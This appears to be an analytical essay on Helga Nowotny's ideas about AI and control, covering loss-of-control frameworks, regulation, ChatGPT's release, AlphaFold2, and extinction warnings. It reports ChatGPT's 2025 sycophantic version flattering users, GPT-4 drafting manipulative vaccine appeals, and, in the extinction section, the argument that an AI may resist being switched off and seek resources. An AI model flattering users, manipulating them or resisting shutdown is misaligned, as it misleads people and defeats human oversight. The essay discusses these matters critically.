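In her 2025 essay, Nowotny calls the idea that AI will let people control their lives an illusion, "a particularly potent one", and writes that Big Tech has come to rival the power of the state. Nowotny, a member of the Complexity Science Hub, spent March 2024 in Paris writing about the illusion of control. The announcement of her stay included the question of whether society is handing control over to Big Tech. That question is hard to reconcile with the view that control is an illusion, since society can only hand over control it has.

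Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that much of the literature on losing control to AI never defines control. By their definition, people are in control if they can choose realistic goals that would not come about anyway, and can usually reach them. This differs from power over other things, which they illustrate with a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook.

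They name four requirements, which can be illustrated with the dam operators from the discussion of digital twins. The operators must be able to set goals and change them, say from storing water in summer to preventing floods in autumn. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, so a broken gauge is as bad as a jammed gate. They need requisite variety, the control-theory term for having enough means to deal with whatever may disturb their plans, including a flood larger than any so far. And the goals of everyone involved must be compatible enough. If the power station downstream earns money by keeping the reservoir full, the operators may lose control even though every gate works.

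Chin and colleagues add that control always depends on who has it and at what level. An AI company can usually control when it releases a product and what it charges, but it has far less control over how people use the product or how fast its rivals move. A government can set goals for AI, but it struggles with the sensing part of the loop because, as Nowotny complains, companies can keep their most advanced algorithms secret. Humanity as a whole lacks the first requirement, a goal, because it has no procedure for agreeing on one.

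Nowotny's two statements are then compatible, because a few companies can have a great deal of power over everyone else without controlling where the process leads. Lee's suggestion that humans may never have been in control is probably true of humanity and the overall direction of technology, but a town that decided to build a sewer and then built it was plainly in control of that project.

Chin and colleagues argue that people can also lose control without any machine gaining it, because disruption is enough and systems far below superhuman intelligence can cause it. This fits Nowotny's view that warnings about AI wiping out humanity distract from present harms, but it gives no reason to dismiss those warnings. Chin and colleagues consider work on AI takeover essential and want to widen the discussion, and a society that has lost control of ordinary matters is unlikely to be better able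 to deal with a dangerous machine.

Their definition is less helpful with the harm that worries Nowotny most. Under a literal reading of it, a man is in control if he chooses attainable goals and attains them, even if a recommender system has spent years shaping what he wants. Nowotny would say he has lost some agency, but she gives no test for distinguishing him from someone whose tastes have merely changed.

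### Responsibility and the machine Leviathan

People are answerable for what they can influence and foresee, whether or not they control the whole system. A driver is to blame for tailgating even though no driver controls the traffic. A company that does much of the steering might find it convenient to say that nobody steers, but that is a poor excuse.

Nowotny thinks digital systems need regulation even if nobody fully steers them. Her 2023 lecture slides follow the question "Who controls agency?" directly with "The necessity of regulation". In her 2025 essay, she grants that too much regulation stifles innovation, but complains that AI has no overarching framework of governance and that Big Tech treats regulation with contempt. Europe's data protection law has not reassured her either. She reports that even many Europeans who take comfort in it admit that it is not enough in practice.

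She also wants stronger public research. Universities lack the computing power and the best algorithms of the private laboratories, which makes it harder to develop AI as a public good. More public money would let people outside the companies check the companies' claims and work on problems with no prospect of profit, though it would not put anyone in charge of the process.

Singapore struck Nowotny on her visits as a country that plans for the future without pretending to know it. She found more debates, workshops and policy measures about the future there than anywhere else. Singapore is a small state with unusually high trust in government, so its approach may not work in many other places. Still, it shows that a government can have some influence over the future without believing that it controls everything.

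Nowotny thinks people should not leave their disagreements to a machine. She compares AI-based decision-making with the Leviathan of the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, the sovereign to whom people give up their right to govern themselves in return for peace. The machine seems to hold more knowledge than any person or group, and it can summarise everyone's point of view. It therefore comes to look like the "only objective arbiter", and people transfer their agency to it because they are tired of arguing.

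The comparison works up to a point. Hobbes's sovereign stands above the quarrelling parties, whereas an AI system usually has an owner with interests in the quarrel. A council that lets a company's software settle a planning dispute makes the company both a party to the dispute and its judge. Nowotny wants people to be able to appeal to human judgement, but she expects that the more automated a system becomes, the more likely it is that appeals will be automated too.

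In her review of Nowotny's book, Herzfeld finds the remedies vague. Nowotny wants AI research to embrace ambiguity and draw on the wisdom of the humanities, and Herzfeld asks how a program could do that without becoming less useful, and whose cultural heritage it should adopt. The publisher's summary, which describes regaining control and turning it into care, is no more specific. The later calls for regulation and public research give a direction but no particular rule.

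Nowotny's own paradox suggests a rule. A regulator could require banks, employers and public offices that act on predictions about people to set some predictions aside at random, treat those people as though no prediction existed, and publish the difference in outcomes. Some of those people would miss out on help that the prediction would have brought, so the rule would suit loans better than emergency medicine. But it would show how much of an algorithm's accuracy came from institutions acting on its predictions.

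## Her reading of ChatGPT and AlphaFold2

A rule like that would make the public part of an announced experiment. Nowotny thinks OpenAI ran an unannounced one when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. In her 2025 essay, she calls the release "a huge experiment" with millions of users, "without asking anyone's consent".

Nowotny had made the complaint in more detail in the German preface of 2023. She writes that ChatGPT had over a million users within a week, and that the first users supplied valuable feedback on everything that could go wrong. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, gained a lead, and its competitors had to follow. No authority had approved the product, and no protocol limited the damage while people tried it out. She contrasts this with medicines, air travel and food, for which governments have built up safety rules, often after something went wrong.

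Nowotny is also mistaken when she claims in the preface that nobody told users they were taking part in a trial. OpenAI called the release a research preview and asked for feedback in its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022). Her objection is stronger when made on behalf of people who never signed up, such as teachers who suddenly had to guess who had written an essay, or authors whose texts OpenAI had used for training.

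Still, OpenAI could hardly have asked all of them for consent. Unlike a patient who can decline to join a drug trial, a teacher can't opt out of a society in which pupils have chatbots. The nearest thing to consent for effects like these is a public decision, so the lack of an approval procedure is the more serious of her two complaints.

The release fits her idea of co-evolution because users changed the product while they were getting used to it. A later episode, which is not her example, shows how. ChatGPT's users can mark a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI gave these marks a larger role in training, so that replies of the kind people liked became more likely. People like it when others agree with them, and the new version flattered its users and praised their bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it believed the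 marks had weakened another training signal that limited flattery. Neither the engineers nor the users had intended this, but OpenAI noticed the problem and withdrew the version within days, so in this case people still had control over the process.

### Persuasion by machines

Nowotny is more worried about the influence of machines on people. In the 2025 essay, she argues that because developers designed generative AI to imitate even intimate conversation, people are open to ever greater manipulation by their "digital others".

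In the German preface, Nowotny gives the example of a paper in which Microsoft researchers showed how GPT-4, in a simulated campaign against vaccination, varied its language to arouse anger, fear, guilt or pride in being different. She adds in the 2025 essay that deception by machines should surprise nobody, since animals and humans evolved ingenious ways of deceiving each other to survive.

The simulation shows that a model can write such appeals, but not that they change anyone's mind. People also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns, and many distrust a message plainly meant to get something from them. A digital companion may avoid that distrust because it seems to have no such purpose. In that case, requiring chatbots to disclose their purpose would help, but only if people become more cautious once they know it.

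### What AlphaFold2 did

Nowotny's example of success is AlphaFold2, a program from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines what it does in the body. Nowotny writes that a student could once spend an entire doctorate on one protein, whereas AlphaFold2 has in principle revealed the structure of about 200 million. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

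AlphaFold2 relies partly on co-evolution in a strict, molecular sense, which Nowotny doesn't mention. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may do harm unless the other changes to match. AlphaFold2 compares the protein with its relatives in other species and looks for positions that tend to change together, because these are probably close to each other in the fold. It learned from known structures how to predict a protein's shape from many such pairs.

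Nowotny attributes AlphaFold2's success to working conditions that few universities can offer. The team had a well-defined, top-priority problem, as much computing power as it wanted and a leader, Jumper, who was willing to take risks. Its members came from statistics, structural biology, computational chemistry, software engineering and other fields. They were also content with a black box, which gives a protein's folded state but not the steps by which it folds. She suggests that a lack of expertise in protein science may have freed some of them to be creative.

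"Well-defined" here means that the question is clearly worded and that proposed answers can be checked. Every two years, in a contest called CASP, researchers predict the shapes of proteins whose structures other laboratories have measured but not yet published. The organisers then compare the predictions with the measurements. In 2020 AlphaFold2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100, which biologists could consult when they disagreed about the program's merits.

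Nowotny presents the team's quick success with AlphaFold2 as research without friction. By friction she means the disagreement, delay and resistance that she thinks human cooperation needs. But AlphaFold2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, so its success depended on the slow work of thousands of scientists who, as she notes herself, had contributed their findings over many years.

Friction can also return after the prediction, because making some stages of research easier may move the bottleneck to later ones, such as testing and checking.

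A hypothetical laboratory produces ten hypotheses a week and tests all ten. With AI it produces twenty, but its experiments speed up by only a fifth, so it tests twelve. The backlog of untested hypotheses grows by eight a week, or 416 a year. The scientists feel twice as productive when they write down ideas, but the laboratory's output of tested results has risen by 20 per cent.

AI can therefore speed up research, as Nowotny says it does, without making it frictionless. She partly anticipates this when she says biologists still have to validate algorithmic predictions by experiment.

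### From the laboratory to society

The main argument of the 2025 essay begins with a new way of combining disciplines, which Nowotny calls "AI interdisciplinarity". Normally a chemist and a statistician who work together have to learn some of each other's language, and they may take months to agree on what the problem is. Nowotny argues that AI makes this unnecessary, because it can divide a task into parts and combine knowledge from different fields directly. One of her examples is a virtual laboratory where several language models, each trained in one discipline, hold "team meetings" and decide what to do next, guided by a human researcher.

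She then predicts that success in the laboratory will tempt companies and governments to use the same approach elsewhere. They may hope that if AI can reconcile chemistry with statistics, it can also reconcile a town's residents with its planners. This is an old technocratic dream, but she thinks it is more realistic now that businesses and public offices use AI to support their decisions.

She thinks the approach fails because social problems are rarely well-defined. The people affected may disagree about whether there is a problem, and some have an interest in denying it. Even widely shared goals such as fairness are hard to turn into the precise instructions an algorithm needs. People reach agreement through negotiation, which takes time, and the agreement remains fragile.

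Suppose, in an example that is not Nowotny's, that a region can afford one hospital for two towns twenty minutes apart. Town A has 9,000 people and town B has 3,000. A program that minimises the average journey per resident would place the hospital in A, where the average is 5 minutes, rather than in B, where it is 15. But the people of B are older and need the hospital four times as often, so the average journey per visit is 11.4 minutes if the hospital is in A and 8.6 if it is in B. Building it halfway would give everyone a 10-minute journey instead of giving one town a 20-minute one.

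Each answer is correct for its own goal, and more data on travel times would not show which goal is right. At a public meeting, somebody from B would probably complain that the planners had counted residents instead of patients. The meeting would take longer than the program, but it would show that the choice was never purely technical.

Nowotny applies the physics of friction more generally. A wheel can't move a car on perfectly smooth ice because it has nothing to push against. Nordal Åkerman, who edited a 1998 book on friction that she contributed to, used the example of war, where nothing goes exactly as planned. Friction keeps people from reaching their goals, but it also keeps them in contact with the world. Nowotny also cites the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who argued that it is easy to reduce friction in computing but hard to have the right amount in the right place.

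Nowotny admits that too much friction can cause havoc, but she doesn't explain how to tell useful friction from waste. The resident who points out that patients matter has improved the decision, while a landowner who drags out the same meeting for two years to raise the price of a plot has only delayed it. One possible test is whether an objection could change a fair-minded person's view of the decision.

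AlphaFold2 is also a poor example of the danger. People from different disciplines worked closely together to build it, so its success shows what human cooperation can achieve with good equipment. The virtual laboratory, in which models take over part of the discussion, would be a better starting point for her argument.

Nowotny also says that AI divides societies. It can do this while removing friction if it removes disagreement from procedures without settling it. If a program closes the hospital in B and people have no meeting where they can object, they may take their anger to social media, where platforms can profit from it. She expects something like this when she warns that the fantasy of a frictionless world may soon meet more friction than people can handle.

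### Cultivating something that has no goal

In her essay, Nowotny calls AI a monster, meaning something unfamiliar that both frightens and fascinates. She does not want to ban it but recommends that people "cultivate" it until it becomes part of a humanistic culture. In research, this would mean leaving time for ideas to mature and including the humanities. Elsewhere, it would mean using AI to connect people with different kinds of knowledge, rather than only to save time and labour.

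Deliberate cultivation can be part of an evolution that has no goal, as the history of wheat shows (again not her example). Wild wheat drops its grains when they are ripe. Early farmers gathered more grain from the plants that held on to theirs, and sowed some of what they had gathered. They wanted food and seed for the next year, and none of them was working towards modern wheat. Over many generations, their harvesting and sowing produced a plant that depends on people to sow it.

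In the same way, people can favour some uses of AI over others without knowing where the whole process will lead. Nowotny accepts that this has limits, since she thinks even a responsible science cannot guarantee the results it wants. But unlike farmers, who decided which seed to sow, most people who are supposed to cultivate AI have no say in which models companies build. Nowotny says AI must meet "explicitly humanistic criteria" before it can be a companion or co-worker, but she doesn't list them, and evolution won't supply them because it favours whatever spreads.

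Cultivation also requires variety, since a farmer with only one kind of plant has nothing to select. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Mapping the Evolution of AI* (2026), Nowotny and the complexity researcher Stefan Thurner lead a project in Vienna to find out whether AI research is narrowing into a "scientific monoculture" dominated by a few technologies, such as large language models. They work with Vittorio Loreto and Luc Steels of Sony's computer science laboratories.

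The team is assembling publications, citations, patents and funding records from AI's 75-year history. It will use language-processing programs to estimate how similar the ideas in different documents are, and networks like biology's family trees to show how ideas passed between subfields. VUB, the Dutch-speaking university in Brussels, reports that Steels treats AI as an ecosystem in which ideas mutate, disappear and sometimes become relevant again decades later. For example, many researchers had given up on neural networks, the basis of today's language models, long before the networks succeeded.

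The team also plans to measure diversity, which depends on how evenly papers are spread across approaches as well as on the number of approaches. Ecologists often calculate the probability that two randomly chosen animals belong to the same species. Dividing 1 by the equivalent probability for papers gives the "effective number" of approaches. If ten approaches to AI each account for 10 per cent of papers, the probability that two random papers share an approach is 0.1, and the effective number is 10. If one approach has 91 per cent and the other nine have 1 per cent each, there are still ten approaches, but the probability is about 0.83 and the effective number is only 1.2.

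Such a result wouldn't prove that the neglected approaches were dying. If a field grew a hundredfold, an approach whose share of the papers fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would still have ten times as many papers as before. The project is still a welcome step for Nowotny, because it could show that one of her worries is wrong.

### Is the warning of extinction a distraction?

In the 2025 essay, Nowotny dismisses the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, adding that humans are still the ones who kill each other. She says that powerful companies that warn of this danger while they keep building AI are creating "a willful distraction" from problems that need attention now, such as job losses, digital addiction and the use of people's data without payment.

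Nowotny's view has hardened since 2023. In the preface, she only asked whether people with an interest in distracting the public were spreading such speculations. She also thought many of the reasons given in that year's open letter for a six-month pause in AI development were sensible, though she considered a pause hardly realistic.

Others share her suspicion. In *KI-Forscherin Theresa Züger* (Bergt, 2026), an interview in the newspaper taz, Züger says that technology executives who talk about the end of humanity want to shift responsibility. Bretschneider (2026), in *Aufgeschobene Apokalypse*, jokes that the industry ranks saving humanity right after the lead over China, market leadership and a stock-market valuation in the billions.

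The suspicion is reasonable about some executives, but it doesn't fit everyone who warns about AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, does not run an AI company. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he urged safety-minded employees to quit, which is unlikely to help their employers. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, which could slow their own industry.

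Those who warn about AI argue roughly that a system pursuing almost any goal will do better if nobody switches it off and if it has more resources, so it may resist control without hating people. They add that developers can't yet reliably give a system the goals they intend, and that if AI takes over the work of improving AI, new versions may arrive faster than people can check them. A critic can question each step, but the motives of the argument's proponents don't determine whether it is sound.

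Nowotny's own theory, that nobody fully steers the co-evolution of humans and digital machines, offers another explanation of why companies warn about the technology and keep developing it. A company may sincerely want all companies to stop but refuse to stop alone, because its rivals would take its place.

The warnings don't seem to have distracted every government either. JETZT's *Vergiss deinen Arbeitsplatz, angeblich gefährdet KI die Menschheit* (2026) reports that a group of states including Austria has called for independent experts to test new models before release. Nowotny criticised the lack of a similar approval procedure in 2023.

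Her other argument is that AI cannot exist without humans, who supply its materials and energy and keep it running. This is true today, but it protects us less than it seems to. Wheat can't exist without farmers, yet people can't simply give up wheat, because billions would go hungry. A society that runs its hospitals and power grids with AI might likewise find that it couldn't switch the machines off without serious harm to people.

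Machines can also do damage while they depend on people. JETZT reports that researchers announced in the summer of 2026 that they had used AI to create viruses not found in nature. These viruses endanger only E. coli bacteria, because the researchers took great care to ensure this. Less careful people might create viruses that endanger other organisms, even with AI that still depends on people.

JETZT also reports that AI models have begun to act on their own in tests. This is far from wiping out humanity, but it fits poorly with Nowotny's statement that digital machines follow the instructions and functions people have designed into them. It is more consistent with her view, shared by many who warn about AI, that interaction produces results nobody planned.

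### Competent rebels

Nowotny's latest book, *Zukunft braucht Weisheit* ("the future needs wisdom"), published in January 2026, focuses less on machines and more on the people who deal with them. It combines an account of her working life with essays on the future and on digital time, and ends with a conversation with her granddaughter. It builds on her English memoir, *Future Needs Wisdom* (Nowotny, 2024), which grew out of her interview with Esposito. In *Wisdom is what our future needs* (Complexity Science Hub, 2026), she explains wisdom as being open to experience and different perspectives, and prepared for unexpected change.

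The book's most practical idea is an appeal to young people, especially scientists, to become "competent rebels" who question what exists but also learn the rules well enough to change it. Rebellion without scientific competence achieves little under political pressure, she writes, and competence alone can turn people into useful idiots or make them irrelevant. She reminds young people that the present rules are human-made and that they have more room to act than they think.

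This partly answers the question of who is supposed to cultivate AI. Someone who understands a system and is willing to object to it can supply the friction she wants. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* fit this description well, although many of them fear the outcome that she calls a distraction. In her account, competent rebels walk the border between insider and outsider and have to know when to cross it. Bengio thinks it is time for safety-minded people in the leading AI companies to cross it.
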